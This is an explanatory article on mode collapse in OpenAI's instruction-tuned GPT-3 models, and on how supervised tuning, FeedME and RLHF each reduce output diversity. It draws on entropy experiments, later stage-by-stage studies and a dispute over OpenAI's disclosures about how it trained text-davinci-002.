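With text-davinci-003, researchers could test a deployed model that OpenAI had actually trained with RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, published by researchers at Conjecture on 20 March 2023, compared text-davinci-003 with text-davinci-002 and, after readers pointed out that davinci was the wrong base model, with code-davinci-002.

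They measured entropy, which Ouyang and colleagues had used to test for bias between two sentences, but over all the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

A uniform choice among 101 numbers has an entropy of 6.66 bits. If one number has a 70% probability and the other 100 share the rest equally, the entropy is 2.87 bits. The API returned probabilities for only some of the tokens, so the researchers also calculated an upper bound on the entropy by spreading the missing probability evenly.

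On janus's original prompt, text-davinci-003 did not collapse to 97. Across four prompts, two of them from janus's post, the researchers found no consistent pattern of higher entropy in the base model. text-davinci-002 collapsed on janus's two prompts, a question with the start of an answer and a conversation with an assistant. It did not collapse on the other two, which imitated a Python session and a command line, or in early attempts to turn those into questions and answers.

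On a fifth prompt, which asked for a number "uniformly at random", the base model had the lowest entropy of the three. The researchers acknowledged that this result was weaker than they had hoped, because text-davinci-002 didn't seem to answer with a number from 0 to 100. The dice test had a similar problem. When a reader tried it on text-davinci-003, the model gave almost no probability to any number from 1 to 6 and was more likely to continue with an "X" or a blank line to fill in.

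The researchers also had base davinci continue the lawyer story at a temperature of 0.3. In six of their first ten continuations, the narrator left or said they were leaving. Three got stuck in repetition. A low temperature makes the most likely ending more common, but the result still shows that text-davinci-002's preferred ending wasn't unique to that model.

On random numbers, the supervised model had collapsed more than the RLHF model. The researchers thought this might be because RLHF penalizes a model for drifting from its starting model. If a model's probabilities stay close enough to those of a model with varied outputs, its entropy must stay close too. But in the InstructGPT paper, the penalty measured drift from the supervised model, not the base model. If OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 in the same way, the penalty would have preserved the supervised model's level of variety, even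 if that model had already collapsed. The penalty also guarantees little about entropy when the permitted drift is large.

Some users had the opposite impression when they asked for poems. One commented on the follow-up that davinci's output was the most varied, followed by text-davinci-002 and then text-davinci-003, whose poems all sounded like greeting cards. The same user argued that measuring entropy at a single token could miss this lack of variety. A model whose stories all lead to a wedding party may still vary the wording along the way, so its next-token entropy can look normal.

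The person who ran the tests agreed that collapse was hard to measure. They had tried comparing whole answers using an OpenAI model that converts text into numbers representing its meaning, but gave up when it rated similar answers as very different. The follow-up is therefore good evidence that RLHF didn't always cause more collapse, but weak evidence about which of the two models was more repetitive overall.

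### Possible causes of the collapse

The change of base model is probably not the main explanation. janus had already suspected that text-davinci-002 was built on code-davinci-002, and had found that code-davinci-002's number predictions were usually very similar to davinci's but seemed unrelated to text-davinci-002's. This suggests that the preference for 97 arose during tuning. The new base may still have contributed to collapse on other prompts, since code-davinci-002 had low entropy on one of them.

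A reader of janus's correction raised another possibility, that text-davinci-002 copied the collapse from RLHF models that had written some of its top-rated samples. Leike's statement about the samples had not ruled this out. The index's phrase "all of our models" makes it more likely that RLHF models contributed, but it doesn't show which models wrote text-davinci-002's samples or what share came from RLHF models.

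The researchers at Conjecture thought it unlikely that text-davinci-002 collapsed to 97 because its training data included samples from RLHF models. text-davinci-003 did not collapse to 97, so they reasoned that samples from RLHF models probably didn't either. This inference is weak because text-davinci-003 came out eight months after text-davinci-002, so its samples are very unlikely to have been in the older model's training data. Earlier RLHF models may have behaved differently.

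FeedME could also have caused collapse without RLHF. If the tuning data contained a single request for a random number and the labeler wrote 97, a model that memorized this example would always answer 97, just as it would always answer 12 if the labeler had written 12. The answers might be perfectly random across many such labelers, but a model trained on any one of them would still be completely collapsed. This could explain why the answers text-davinci-002 gave most often were unrelated to the base model's, although nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the data contained such requests.

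Rating answers individually doesn't correct the problem. If earlier models gave 97 in 40% of their answers, and labelers found every number equally acceptable, about 40% of the top-rated answers would also be 97. A labeler who sees one answer has no reason to mark it down for being common. Reward models in RLHF have the same weakness because they also score one answer at a time.

Some loss of variety was probably intended. Another reader argued that if a model thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true, it should answer "probably" every time, rather than "yes" 80% of the time and "no" otherwise. That argument works for factual questions, but not when the model is asked to simulate rolling a fair die, because the answers should then vary.

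### Loss of variety at each training stage

Later researchers could measure the effect of supervised fine-tuning on its own, because some developers had published a version of their model from each stage of training. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Meta's Llama 3.1 base model with several tuned versions. They asked each for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 usable answers. The base model's answers were much closer to uniform, while the tuned versions strongly favored 7. Among the tuned versions, the one with only supervised fine-tuning gave the least uneven answers.

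They also had the models play rock paper scissors and hide and seek against a program that had access to their probabilities and made the best response to the most likely move, so a predictable player would lose. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. A perfectly random player would score 0 on average in rock paper scissors and 71.4 in hide and seek. The later versions add DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning.

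| Game and model size | Base | Supervised | DPO | Full recipe, with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock paper scissors, 8 billion parameters | −21.6 | −25.4 | −34.9 | −40.1 |
| Rock paper scissors, 70 billion | −15.0 | −21.3 | −34.0 | −33.6 |
| Hide and seek, 8 billion | 33.8 | −18.2 | −50.0 | −55.2 |
| Hide and seek, 70 billion | 51.0 | 6.2 | −30.2 | −33.6 |

In hide and seek, the largest drop came with supervised training, at 52 points for the smaller model and 45 for the larger. In rock paper scissors, the drop was larger with DPO than with supervised training. The final reinforcement-learning stage made comparatively little difference in either game. Supervised training was therefore enough to make a model much more predictable, though the size of the effect depended on the task.

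In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that output diversity also depended on the training data. They studied Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters, by sampling 16 answers to each prompt and measuring how much the answers differed in meaning. The changes below are averages over 15 tasks, as percentages of the base model's diversity.

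| Version | Supervised training | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, for step-by-step reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, for direct answers | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, reinforcement learning only | None | None | −7 | 93% |

The Think version is the closest parallel to the idea that text-davinci-002 inherited its collapse. Its supervised data consisted of about 2.3 million answers from two other models, including DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning. Imitating these answers removed more variety than any other stage in the study. Karouzos and colleagues attributed this to having only two sources. They didn't test whether the source models' reinforcement learning contributed, so the result shows that a model can lose variety by imitating other models but doesn't establish that RLHF was the original cause.

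The Instruct version, which was trained on a wider range of sources, lost less variety at this stage. But OpenAI's data differed from that of both versions, since FeedME combined human demonstrations with selected samples. The RL-Zero result is also weak evidence about RLHF, because those models learned mostly from tasks that a program could check, not from human preferences. The RL-Zero models kept their variety but were much less accurate than Think, solving 50–61% of school mathematics problems compared with 93%.

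Part of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When the researchers counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one programming test, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions.

Two other studies from 2026 seem to disagree about supervised training. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) found that supervised training reduced the variety of stories and other open-ended answers, and that more tuning examples reduced it further. Among released models, it found that larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger tuned models wrote less varied ones. Some of the released models had also been through preference training, so the experiment that varied the number of examples is better evidence about supervised training.

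*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reported the opposite result after training four models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Three of the models were too repetitive before training, and the typical chance that two of their answers matched was 1.6 to 2.9 times as high as among the people surveyed. With enough data, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, where some models had started out more varied than human programmers, training reduced the variety.

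The results are compatible because supervised training moves a model towards the variety of its tuning data. Skobelev and colleagues proved a version of this. If $C(p)$ and $C(q)$ are the chances of two matching answers in the data's true distribution and the model, then

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)},$$

where the KL divergence on the right measures how much worse the model predicts the data than a perfect model would. As the model's predictions improve, its variety must approach that of the data. Survey answers are varied, so training on them adds variety. Springer and colleagues used instruction data with a narrow range of content, so more training removed it.

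FeedME could therefore have caused the collapse by itself if its top-rated answers were uniform enough or if the model memorized a small number of them, but FeedME didn't make collapse inevitable. Without OpenAI's tuning data, outsiders can't tell whether text-davinci-002 learned its habits from demonstrations, from RLHF models' samples or from training too long on too few examples.

### The dispute over OpenAI's conduct

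In February 2025, a LessWrong user accused OpenAI of lying about how it trained these models. The user had previously believed that OpenAI was honest about its research, whatever its other faults, and considered this case clear enough to change their mind.

Another user replied that OpenAI had never explicitly claimed text-davinci-002 was the same as the model in the InstructGPT paper. They thought the mistake was easy to make without reading the documentation very carefully, and said that individual researchers had corrected it but OpenAI as an organization had done little to do so.

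The accuser replied that they and many others had made the mistake, and asked for one example of someone who had avoided it before the index appeared. They also objected that the Leike statement the other user had linked came after the index. They said they were accusing OpenAI of lying, or at least of being extremely misleading, for ten months of 2022, and were less sure about the period after that.

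It is hard to argue that OpenAI lied, because it disclosed the different method in a footnote to the post that announced the new default models. But the footnote described the method only as similar, so even a careful reader couldn't have learned from it whether OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train the deployed models. The post also came out seven weeks before text-davinci-002, so it couldn't have settled how OpenAI trained that model.

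Statements by individual researchers do little to defend OpenAI if they came only at the end of the disputed months. janus's sources knew the truth before the index appeared, but they shared it privately. "Misleading" is therefore a fair description of OpenAI's public account, though neither side produced evidence about whether anyone at OpenAI intended to mislead.

The accuser's figure of ten months fits the late-November date for the index better than the October date they gave. OpenAI released text-davinci-002 in mid-March, so the period for that model was about eight and a half months.

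### What is known about each model's training

An archived copy of the model index survives. The table combines it with the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI's other publications and later reports.

| Model | Documented by OpenAI | Reported second-hand or inferred | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | The early Playground model learned from a subset of the demonstrations | This early model was davinci-instruct-beta | Number of demonstrations; training settings |
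| davinci-instruct-beta-v3 | OpenAI used it to write questions and answers for a tutorial | Nothing about its training | Method and data |
| text-davinci-001 | FeedME, on GPT-3 | Samples came from a mix of earlier models, with probably very few from base models | Number of samples; whether RLHF models wrote any of them |
| text-curie-001 and text-babbage-001 | FeedME | The same mix of earlier models supplied the samples | Whether larger models wrote the samples |
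| text-ada-001 | Nothing about its training | Two research groups classed it as a FeedME model | Method and data |
| text-davinci-002 | FeedME, on code-davinci-002 | The same mix of earlier models supplied the samples | Whether RLHF models wrote any of the samples; how the data differed from text-davinci-001's |
| text-davinci-003 | PPO against a reward model trained on human comparisons | It shared a base with text-davinci-002 | Which supervised model PPO started from; how the data differed from text-davinci-002's |
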